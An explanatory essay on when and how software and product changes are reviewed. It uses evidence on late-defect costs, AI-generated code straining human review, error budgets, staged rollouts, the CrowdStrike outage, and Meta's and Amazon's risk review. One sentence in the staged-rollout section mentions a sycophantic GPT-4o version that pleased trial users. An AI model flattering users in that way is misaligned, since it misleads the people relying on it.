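People often justify early review by saying that a fault costs ten or a hundred times more to fix late in a project. The argument is reasonable, because one wrong sentence in a requirements document can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and several pages of user documentation, all of which someone then has to change.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim to its sources. Nearly every citation led to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who reported the effect in 1976 and set it out in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm used data from large 1970s projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His chart shows costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery for the larger projects, and less steeply for small ones. The individual data points were never published.

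There is less later evidence than the number of citations suggests. Menzies and colleagues examined a table of nine "studies" of the effect and found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Several of the others were invented examples. The other real evidence they found was inconsistent. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more to fix after delivery than early in the project, whereas at NASA's Johnson Space Center, some classes of non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late.

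They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted 61 days. The developers logged their time by the minute and recorded the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. To estimate how much time each defect took, the researchers divided the working time spent on a review or test by the number of defects removed in it. That time includes finding the defect, fixing it and checking the fix.

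| Stage at which the defect arose | Median minutes per defect at the earliest review measured | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

No increase in the study came close to a hundredfold. The only statistically significant one was for defects from the planning stage, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. The researchers concluded that it is not a general law that defects take longer to fix when found later, though this may still hold for some projects.

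However, the study is better evidence against a huge increase than against a moderate one. The researchers tested whether late defects were "very much" harder to resolve, and their tests disregarded small effects. In every row of the table, the median time in integration testing is 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as at the earliest review. Each difference could be noise, but a doubling would matter to a team with hundreds of defects.

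The study has other limits. Every project used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews that came from the institute where two of the researchers worked. Developers removed 44% of defects before coding, which may have left few serious design faults to find late. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. The researchers did not account for severity, and the data stop at delivery, after which the costs might be highest.

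Facebook's post *Fix Fast* reports that engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they find it while coding and in hours if they find it during review, but that a fix can take days once the defect reaches production. The post calls this increase exponential but gives no sample size or distribution.

The two accounts may be measuring different things. Menzies and colleagues counted minutes of work before delivery. Facebook's count of days seems to include waiting, some of it while the company looks for the right person. Among tasks that passed through at least three owners, reassignment took nearly half of the total time. Late discovery could therefore add a lot of delay without adding much work. The delay is what matters for a release decision, because a team with three days left before launch can't use a 30-minute fix if the problem takes a week to reach the right engineer.

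The evidence doesn't support a fixed multiple, such as a hundred, for how much more late changes cost. The case for early review is probably strongest where a mistake is hard to undo, as with the basic architecture of a large system. Menzies and colleagues cite a million-line missile defence system in which late changes did not become much more expensive, and Boehm attributed this to the team's effort to remove architectural risks early.

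### What early review can miss or make worse

Moving review earlier can also shift specialist work onto developers. A security team that used to test the finished product might give developers a checklist, an analyser and a threat-modelling template, and expect them to do the rest. Zoncolan avoids some of this by sending uncertain findings to a security engineer first, but that requires staff, and the engineer on call has limited time. If a company gives developers this work without also assigning experts to help them, its reviews may get worse.

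False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a tool seems accurate. Suppose 2% of changes contain a certain kind of fault, and an analyser catches 80% of these faults while wrongly flagging 5% of sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. About three out of four alarms are false, so developers would soon have good reason to ignore them.

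The number of tools adds to the problem. At Facebook, a single change could generate hundreds of signals from tests, analysers and other monitoring, and an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. Facebook responded by removing duplicate reports and shutting off sources that rarely led to useful action. Each team that adds an early check sees its benefit, but developers have to deal with all of the checks, so someone probably needs the authority to turn some off.

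Early review can reduce the number of faults left for later checks to find, but it can't replace those checks, because some faults only appear in a finished system. Two components can each pass review and still fail together, and heavy traffic can expose problems that nobody saw in the code. When Calcagno and colleagues wrote about Infer, Facebook still froze a version of its app every two weeks and gave it to employees for another two weeks, to find bugs that showed up only in use, before a staged rollout. The company wanted to shorten the period of internal use but expected to keep some of it for slower analyses.

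### AI-written code and AI reviewers

Code review only works this way if reviewers have time to read the code, and AI has made that harder. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, the number of significant lines in a typical change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code. AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting. Meta now lets software approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

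*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

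| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the period. As the number of pull requests grew, the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This looks rather like the rubber-stamping people complain about in change boards, though a silent approval may also mean the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong.

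The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no rise in quick follow-up fixes after AI-written changes. But these are crude measures of quality, because a security flaw can go unnoticed for months and code can become harder to maintain without anyone reversing a change. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so the figures may not be typical.

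Review seems to have become less detailed in open-source AI projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code review at 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. The share of non-AI pull requests that were reviewed stayed at about 80%, so a company that tracked only whether reviews happened would have missed the decline. Some of the drop may come from longer code that needs fewer comments per line, and the "non-AI" group probably includes some undetected AI use.

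AI can also do the reviewing, but developers have acted on few of its comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. For the four tools with enough data, developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments, compared with 60% of comments from human reviewers on the same projects. Developers addressed a larger share of comments from tools that commented on specific lines than from tools that commented on a whole file. They were also more likely to address comments that were short, included example code, or came from a review that a developer had asked for.

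These comments arrived during code review, just as Infer's did when it reached 70%. Good timing is not enough if developers don't find the comments useful. Infer looked for a narrow set of faults, and its team had spent a long time making it accurate, whereas the AI tools commented on almost anything.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer tools. The study covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Because the agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. But developers also had to sort through about 73,000 unadopted suggestions from the agents, compared with 11,000 from people.

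In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so the comment may still have helped. A low adoption rate therefore somewhat understates the value of AI review. AI models have improved a lot since these data were collected, so adoption rates for current tools could be considerably higher.

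It is not yet clear whether AI reviewers save people time overall. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that review time fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI gradually and by 4.5 days in those that moved quickly to AI agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had quickly adopted earlier AI reviewers. The reductions don't prove that reviewers have less to do, because time per thousand lines can also fall when changes get longer.

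*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI to help with reviews. They reported slightly more difficulty with reviewing than those who had not. This may be because checking AI comments, which 89% of developers said they do, adds work, or because people with the heaviest review loads are the most likely to use AI.

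## Conditions agreed in advance and review sorted by risk

Reviewers who face more changes than they can read can save effort by agreeing with engineering teams in advance on what would stop a release, and by keeping their closest attention for the changes that could do the most harm. Agreeing in advance also changes how a refusal feels to the team. A reviewer who blocks a launch three days beforehand is then holding the team to a decision it made months earlier, when it had nothing waiting to ship, rather than setting one person's judgement against everyone else's plans.

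### Google's error budget

At Google, the condition is often a service level objective (SLO), a target for how reliably a service should work. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. Suppose a service should work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is

(1 − 0.999) × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

Once the service has been down for that long, risky releases stop. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template for an imaginary game service, counts failed requests instead of minutes. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, the same target allows 1,000 of them to fail. When the service exceeds its budget for the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target.

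The people who build and run the service agree on the target, usually with a product manager who can judge how much failure customers will tolerate. Thurgood's template also settles likely disputes in advance. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget. It may continue developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has already frozen its releases. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

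The agreement limits both parties. While the service is within its target, releases go ahead under the normal rules, so an operations engineer can't hold one up just because it might cause a few errors. The team can also watch the budget shrink, which gives it time to act. In a worked example from Google Cloud, a fault uses up the budget one and a half times as fast as the target allows, so a 30-day budget lasts 20 days. The engineer on call gets a ticket around day 5 and brings in the developers around day 7. Their fix goes live on day 16 but doesn't work, and releases stop on day 20. The developers have had almost two weeks' notice, but they can no longer practically undo two weeks of daily releases to find the one that caused the fault.

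The cutoff can be arbitrary. If the budget covers the most recent 30 days, a 43-minute outage doesn't stop releases, but a 44-minute outage stops them for about a month, as does a four-hour outage. A team that faces a month's freeze for exceeding the budget by less than a minute will ask for an exception, and every exception makes the next one harder to refuse. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as the standard response to a run of bad releases, but says the freeze can be seen as a last resort.

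A freeze also helps only if releases are causing the failures. Thurgood's template attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. At the British financial firms that the FCA studied, the figure was 17% of material incidents, so the same freeze would probably have achieved much less there. The method also works only for failures that a company can count and can tolerate in small numbers, so it would not suit leaks of medical records. The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are also conditions set in advance, but they have to rely on tests, because waiting for real disasters would defeat their purpose.

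The claim that teams resent an agreed freeze less than a reviewer's veto is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement.

### Readiness reviews and launch checklists

An error budget doesn't measure whether a new service is fit to run. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes how the company's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep important services running, use a production readiness review to decide whether to take on a service. More development teams ask for their help than they can serve, so passing the review gets a team help it wants. If a service falls short, the SREs don't take it over until it improves.

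One to three SREs carry out the review. They first agree with the developers on an SLO, a timetable and any disruptive design changes. They then study the design, the code and recent incidents, using a checklist specific to the service. Typical questions are whether updates affect an unreasonably large share of the system at once and whether someone gets an alert when users' requests fail. The SREs rank the improvements by importance, negotiate the list with the developers and help to make the changes. Finally, they train the rest of their team and take over the service in steps.

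Unlike members of a change advisory board, the reviewers here have a stake in what they approve, because their own team will have to deal with a fragile service when it breaks.

The original version of this review mostly covered services that had already launched, and Google came to see this late start as the review's main limitation. Each review also took two or three SREs two or three quarters, and teams had to wait quarters for one to begin. Google first responded by bringing SREs in during design. When developers chose an imperfect design for good reasons, SREs who had taken part in the decision were less likely to reopen it before launch.

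But joining earlier takes more of the reviewers' time, and some of that time goes to products that never attract many users. Google's second solution was to build the conditions into shared software. If the company's standard framework already handles logging, monitoring and overload in an approved way, a team that builds on it meets many of the requirements without asking anyone.

Smaller launches get a lighter check, in which one or two SREs spend a few hours on the design and then advise the team on the risky parts. Google also uses launch checklists, which pair each question with an action. If the service stores user data, for example, the team has to arrange backups. Developers can read the list months before launch and plan for it. But checklists grow, since every failure suggests another question. At one point Google required a vice president's approval to add a question.

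### Approving future changes to a medical device

A regulator can agree conditions in advance too. In the United States, a company that sells an AI medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that the company plans to retrain as new data arrive. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

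The company has to describe the specific changes it expects to make and assess their benefits and risks. It also has to set out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set (an invented figure) and raise no more false alarms than the old one. The company proposes these limits itself and knows them before it spends any money on retraining. If the new version finds only 89% of the strokes, the company can't release it under the plan.

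Agreeing on conditions in advance also creates weaknesses. A plan can only cover changes that the company foresees, and software that moved from detecting strokes to recommending treatment would generally need a new review. The FDA has to judge the thresholds before anyone knows how the new version will perform. It then relies largely on the company to run the tests honestly, and on the test set still resembling hospital patients several years later.

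### Staged rollout as a review

Tests before release can only cover situations that somebody thought of. In a staged rollout, the first users provide a further test. The team compares their crashes and errors with everyone else's, and waits long enough for problems to appear before it widens the release. If the team writes down beforehand which measurements would stop the rollout, each stage becomes a small gate. A refusal at that point causes little disruption, because it holds the release at its current stage for a while instead of cancelling a launch.

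The size of the first stage limits what the team can find. Suppose a fault affects one user in 1,000, independently. The chance that at least one person in a stage of *n* users runs into it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 63% for 1,000 users and 95% for 3,000. Even then, the team has to notice one extra crash among all the ordinary ones.

Google sometimes begins a release with a "dark launch", in which it sends the new service a copy of some users' real requests and discards the responses. This lets engineers test the service with real traffic without exposing users to its mistakes.

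A staged release catches only the harms a company measures. OpenAI's trial users, for example, responded well to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so their responses did not reveal the problem. A week-long stage will also miss harms that take months to develop. The people in the first stage face the most risk, usually without knowing it.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In July 2024 it had two ways of updating Falcon on customers' machines. One was to release a new version of the program, which CrowdStrike calls the sensor. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put new versions through automated and manual testing, then released them in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone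 else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The second route was for Rapid Response Content, small files that define the suspicious behaviour the sensor should detect. CrowdStrike needed to send these out quickly as new attacks appeared, and it stressed that they were configuration data, not code. An automated validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release the files in stages.

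CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version from February 2024, which introduced a new type of detection rule. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, partly because the tests and the first four rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it.

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The validator was written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so it passed the rule. Sensors tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, but the disruption reached hospitals and airlines.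 Withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that were stuck in a loop of restarts, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of sensors back online.

CrowdStrike had based its confidence in the new rule on the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier rules. None of these had exercised the 21st input, so their clean record was not evidence that the new rule was safe.

Five of the company's six findings concern the mismatch and the checks that missed it. The sixth is that the company should release each new rule in stages, which would have limited the damage even though nobody suspected the mismatch. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short first stage would probably have exposed the mismatch, because the crash came as soon as a sensor applied the rule to the next relevant event.

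The fast route existed because customers are open to an attack until they receive the rule that detects it. But a short pause after the first 1% would have delayed protection only slightly. DORA recommends making the normal change process fast enough to use in an emergency, so that teams don't need a separate route with fewer checks. CrowdStrike has since added stages, with monitoring after each, and lets customers choose when and where they receive these files.

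### Sorting changes by risk

CrowdStrike had in effect sorted its updates by whether they contained code or data. It released code carefully and data quickly, although a bad data file could crash a computer just as bad code could. It is better to sort changes by what would happen if they went wrong.

Some sorting by risk is hard to avoid. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval, because people then can't give proper attention to the changes that need it. It recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The questions below are typical ones for sorting changes.

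| Question | Points towards specialist review | Points towards the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could a failure be? | The change affects payments, medical decisions or children's data | The change corrects the wording of a help page |
| How many people could it reach at once? | Every customer | A few employees, or 1% of users |
| Can the team undo it? | It deletes records or discloses private data | The team can switch it off within minutes |
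| Has the organisation handled this before? | It uses data in a new way | It repeats a change for which a rule exists |

A low-risk change might need only automated tests and a teammate's approval. A change that could do serious harm goes to specialists, ideally while the team is still designing it. One alarming answer on the risk questionnaire should be enough to require specialist review. If a company adds up scores instead, a change that deletes customers' records can avoid that review because it looks harmless on every other question.

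Sorting changes by risk saves specialists a great deal of time, but it misses some dangerous changes. If specialists have 40 hours to review 1,000 changes, 50 of which are dangerous, they can spend 2.4 minutes on each. If a sorting system sends them only 45 of the dangerous changes and 38 harmless ones, they can spend about 29 minutes on each, but they never see the other five dangerous changes. If the short reviews would have caught 30% of the dangerous changes, or 15, the longer reviews have to catch at least a third of the 45 to do as well. That seems likely for faults a specialist can find by reading, so sorting is probably worthwhile.

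The benefit is less certain in practice. In the surveys behind *Accelerate*, organisations that required approval only for high-risk changes did not perform significantly better or worse. The FCA's figures also suggest that many incidents come from changes that would be sorted into faster review. Major changes failed more often than others but accounted for only about 2,600 of at least 16,000 incidents, or roughly 16%, though many of the other incidents may have been small.

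A team will complain if a harmless change is delayed in the specialist queue, but not if a dangerous one gets quick approval on the fast path. The second error does no harm until the change goes wrong, so a company that listens only to complaints will loosen its sorting over time. The team also usually supplies the answers that determine a change's risk score, since it knows the change best, and it has the most to gain from a low score. Rechecking a random sample of changes rated low-risk helps with both problems, as does sorting by facts that the team can't easily misrepresent.

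### Amazon's rules after its 2026 outages

Amazon had to choose how to sort changes for review after its retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes.

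Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon temporarily tightened its rules for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments, according to internal documents cited in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes Treadwell calling this "controlled friction". The controls included review of code changes by two people, mandatory documentation and audits by executives, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

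These accounts can be reconciled, because a rule covering every change to the payment system also covers AI-assisted changes without singling them out. Sorting by system seems the better choice. Engineers can use a chatbot's suggestion without recording it, and a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that Amazon does connect with AI. It is much easier to check whether a change touches the payment system. The drawback is that trivial changes to those 335 systems also get extra review, which is easier to accept for 90 days than permanently.

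Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took a similar step after a smaller outage in December 2025 that the *Financial Times* linked to an AI agent. AWS blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. *The Stack* points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has less freedom to decide which changes to review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012, and a settlement in 2020 cost the company $5 billion. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the 2020 order requires a detailed product review or a privacy and security risk assessment for each new or modified product. Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*.

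For years, human assessors had to approve Meta's updates before release. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks or those where the team wanted more feedback. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions* adds, citing The Information, that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

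This greatly improves the timing of review, because a team that learns its requirements on the first day can design for them and doesn't have to wait in a queue. The critics objected to the loss of an independent reviewer. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A current employee close to the process called the change "fairly irresponsible".

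Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals: "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write the rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and the system applies them. A person reviews anything the system flags or the rules don't cover. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as deciding. Even if people write every rule, something has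 to determine which rules fit a new product. That depends on the team's answers, and a team may not realize that its feature raises a new problem.

Meta went ahead with the plan. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk and novel ones. By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes manual work as "the fallback — not the default". Protti says that the system also scans proposals and code during development and that experts double-check its work. When a product raises a question that no rule covers, senior specialists decide it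 and Meta turns the decision into a new rule. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, provided that new questions reach them.

Protti writes that the results are clear, but gives no figures for how many risks the old and new systems missed. The FTC could ask for them, although Meta now disputes its authority. A lawyer for the company has told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

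Auditing a small random sample of the system's decisions can give a rough estimate of its error rate, but it will miss most of the errors. Suppose the system handles 90% of 1,800 reviews a month, or 1,620, and wrongly clears 1% of them, about 16. If auditors recheck a random 5%, they will look at 81 cases and on average find fewer than one of the 16. Over a year they would probably find around ten. Most of the wrongly cleared products would stay in use without a second review, and if the audit comes after launch, even the ones that auditors find will already have reached users.

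## Who can say no, and how the answer is put

When Meta replaced human approval with an automatic list of requirements, it changed the form of the review decision as well as its timing. A reviewer can approve or reject a release, list the conditions for it, or describe the risk and leave a named executive to accept it. The form of the decision affects what the team can do next and who takes the blame if the release hurts someone.

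### Three forms of answer

In the file-sharing example, the feature checks permissions in the user's browser. The fix takes eight days, and the team has three days until release. A security reviewer could answer in any of these ways:

| Form | What the reviewer writes | What the team can do next | Who takes the blame if harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Not approved" | Ask why, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal to someone senior | The reviewer, if the answer was yes |
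| Conditions | "Release it to customers once the server checks permissions. Until then, employees only" | Meet the conditions, or release in the restricted form | The team if it ignored a condition, the reviewer if the list missed something |
| Risk statement | "Anyone who alters a request can open any customer's file. The head of product must sign to release before the fix" | Fix the problem, or persuade the executive to sign | The executive who signed |

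When a reviewer rejects a release without comment, the team learns little about what to fix. If the release is three days away, the team may find it quicker to appeal than to find out what would change the reviewer's mind. Approval without comment lets the team say afterwards that security cleared the release, so the team has less reason to look for faults itself.

Conditions are more useful when the reviewer knows what would make the release safe. In this case, employees could have the feature on time and customers could have it five days later. But a reviewer can't write good conditions for a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, and a team can satisfy the wording of a condition without reducing the danger.

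A risk statement suits a disagreement about whether a known risk is worth taking. Suppose the flaw has a 2% chance of causing a breach before the fix is ready, and a breach would cost $5 million, including the harm to customers. The expected loss is

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

If a five-day delay costs $60,000, the company should wait, but at $300,000 it should probably release, at least on these figures. A reviewer who is blamed for breaches but not for delays has a reason to refuse in both cases, while a product manager whose bonus depends on launches has a reason to release in both. An executive who is accountable for both breaches and delays has a reason to weigh one against the other.

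This argument for a named executive depends on the executive still being in the job when the harm comes to light, and on the company paying for it. If most of the $5 million falls on customers who never find out what happened, the executive's incentives are much like the product manager's.

### What happens to accepted risks

A risk accepted with one signature can remain for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found an extreme example at NASA. Foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

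NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards to the shuttle. It classed 4,222 of them as failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, or about 77%. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so many of the waivers may have been unavoidable. But more than 36% of them, at least 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

Some space shuttle hazard reports called a danger an "Accepted Risk" on the basis of earlier flights. Those flights are weak evidence of safety, because a fault with a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight has a 78% chance of causing no loss in 25 flights. Each safe return would make the next signature easier to get, even though the danger was unchanged.

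Small risks also add up. If executives separately accept 50 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39%. Each executive could honestly describe the risk they signed for as small. The Columbia investigators found that no one in the shuttle programme's management was responsible for a combined assessment of risk above the level of individual subsystems. A company that uses risk acceptance therefore needs someone to keep the total, and it probably needs an expiry date on every signature.

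### Reviewers who rely on persuasion

Many people who review AI products for ethical problems have had no formal power to give any of these answers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the effort to find and reduce harm from AI products. Fourteen of them worked on it alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

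Several people said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. One volunteer who had noticed ethical problems said, "More senior people are making the decisions." In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release.

These reviewers often had to translate their findings into terms that product teams cared about, such as clicks, new users and revenue. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch would be cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others warned about the risk to the company's reputation, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. The reputational argument may persuade a team, but it works badly for harms unlikely to reach the news.

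The 26 interviewees were recruited through personal recommendations, and 21 of them were in the United States. The interviews took place in late 2019, before the current race to release AI products. The interviews show what problems some reviewers had, but not how common those problems are now.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found that the companies' ethics policies had little connection with what product teams did. Ethics workers lacked formal authority, so they had to rely on influence and charisma. They struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they needed. Raising a problem also carried a personal risk, which Ali and colleagues suggest may be especially high for people from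 marginalised backgrounds.

Requiring an executive's signature could shift some of that risk away from the reviewer. The reviewer would no longer have to persuade anyone to get an answer recorded. But a company that ignores its ethics policies could ignore this rule too.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call the people responsible for this work "ethics owners". Drawing on interviews and fieldwork, they describe three common beliefs in Silicon Valley that shape the job: that talented engineers are the best judges of what they build, that ethical problems have technical solutions, and that ethics must be compatible with what the market rewards. Companies may find a checklist easier to accept than an outsider's refusal because the refusal conflicts with all three beliefs and the checklist with none. But the checklist's compatibility with these beliefs is also a reason to doubt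 that accepting it changes much.

### Checklists and developers' reasons for ignoring review

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*). Participants thought a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support individuals who were already pressing for fairness. Madaio and colleagues also warn that people may misuse checklists that don't fit their needs, for example by treating a difficult ethical question as a box to tick.

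The participants helped to write this checklist, so they may have liked it better than a team would like one sent by head office. A later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, looked at how 13 practitioners in seven organisations adapted the checklist to their own products. Adapting it created new work and disagreements about who was responsible for it. A list of conditions may therefore look cheaper than a human reviewer partly because the product team has to interpret it.

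Developers may neglect review even when they think it is important. Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, interviewed 13 developers and found that their teams ranged from those that dealt with security throughout development to those that hardly considered it. Some teams would have had to divide up their work differently to follow the recommended practices, and they saw that as an unreasonable demand. Company culture, outside pressure and past security incidents also affected how teams handled security.

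Assal and Chiasson (2019) conducted a follow-up survey of 123 developers in North America for *Think secure from the beginning* and found that most did not dismiss security. The obstacles the developers described often came from a lack of organisational support. They were describing their own motives, so their accounts may be flattering. But if the accounts are broadly right, a reviewer who sets a condition and offers some help would probably get further than one who only refuses.

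### Would a veto at every level work?

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled, including ordinary employees, internal committees, investors and board members.

This would make it much harder to release a dangerous product. Suppose ten people each have a veto, each would independently recognise 30% of dangerous releases, and each would wrongly refuse 5% of sound ones:

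| | One person with a veto | Ten people with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases that go ahead | 70% | 3% |
| Sound releases that go ahead | 95% | 60% |

With ten vetoes, the company would also block 40% of its sound releases. Blocking that many might be justified for systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, but hardly for new photo filters. In practice the ten people would share information and make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. The workshop's participants were a highly self-selected group interested in responsible AI, and they did not have to run the company.

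A reviewer's veto is weaker if an executive can overrule it, but it is still useful if overruling it leaves a record. The executive then has to explain why the reviewer was wrong, and anyone investigating a later accident can read the explanation.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared a verdict, a list of conditions and a risk statement with the timing of review held constant. The interview studies can't isolate the effect of the answer's form, because organisations that use different forms also differ in when they review, how much power reviewers have and how much their leaders care.

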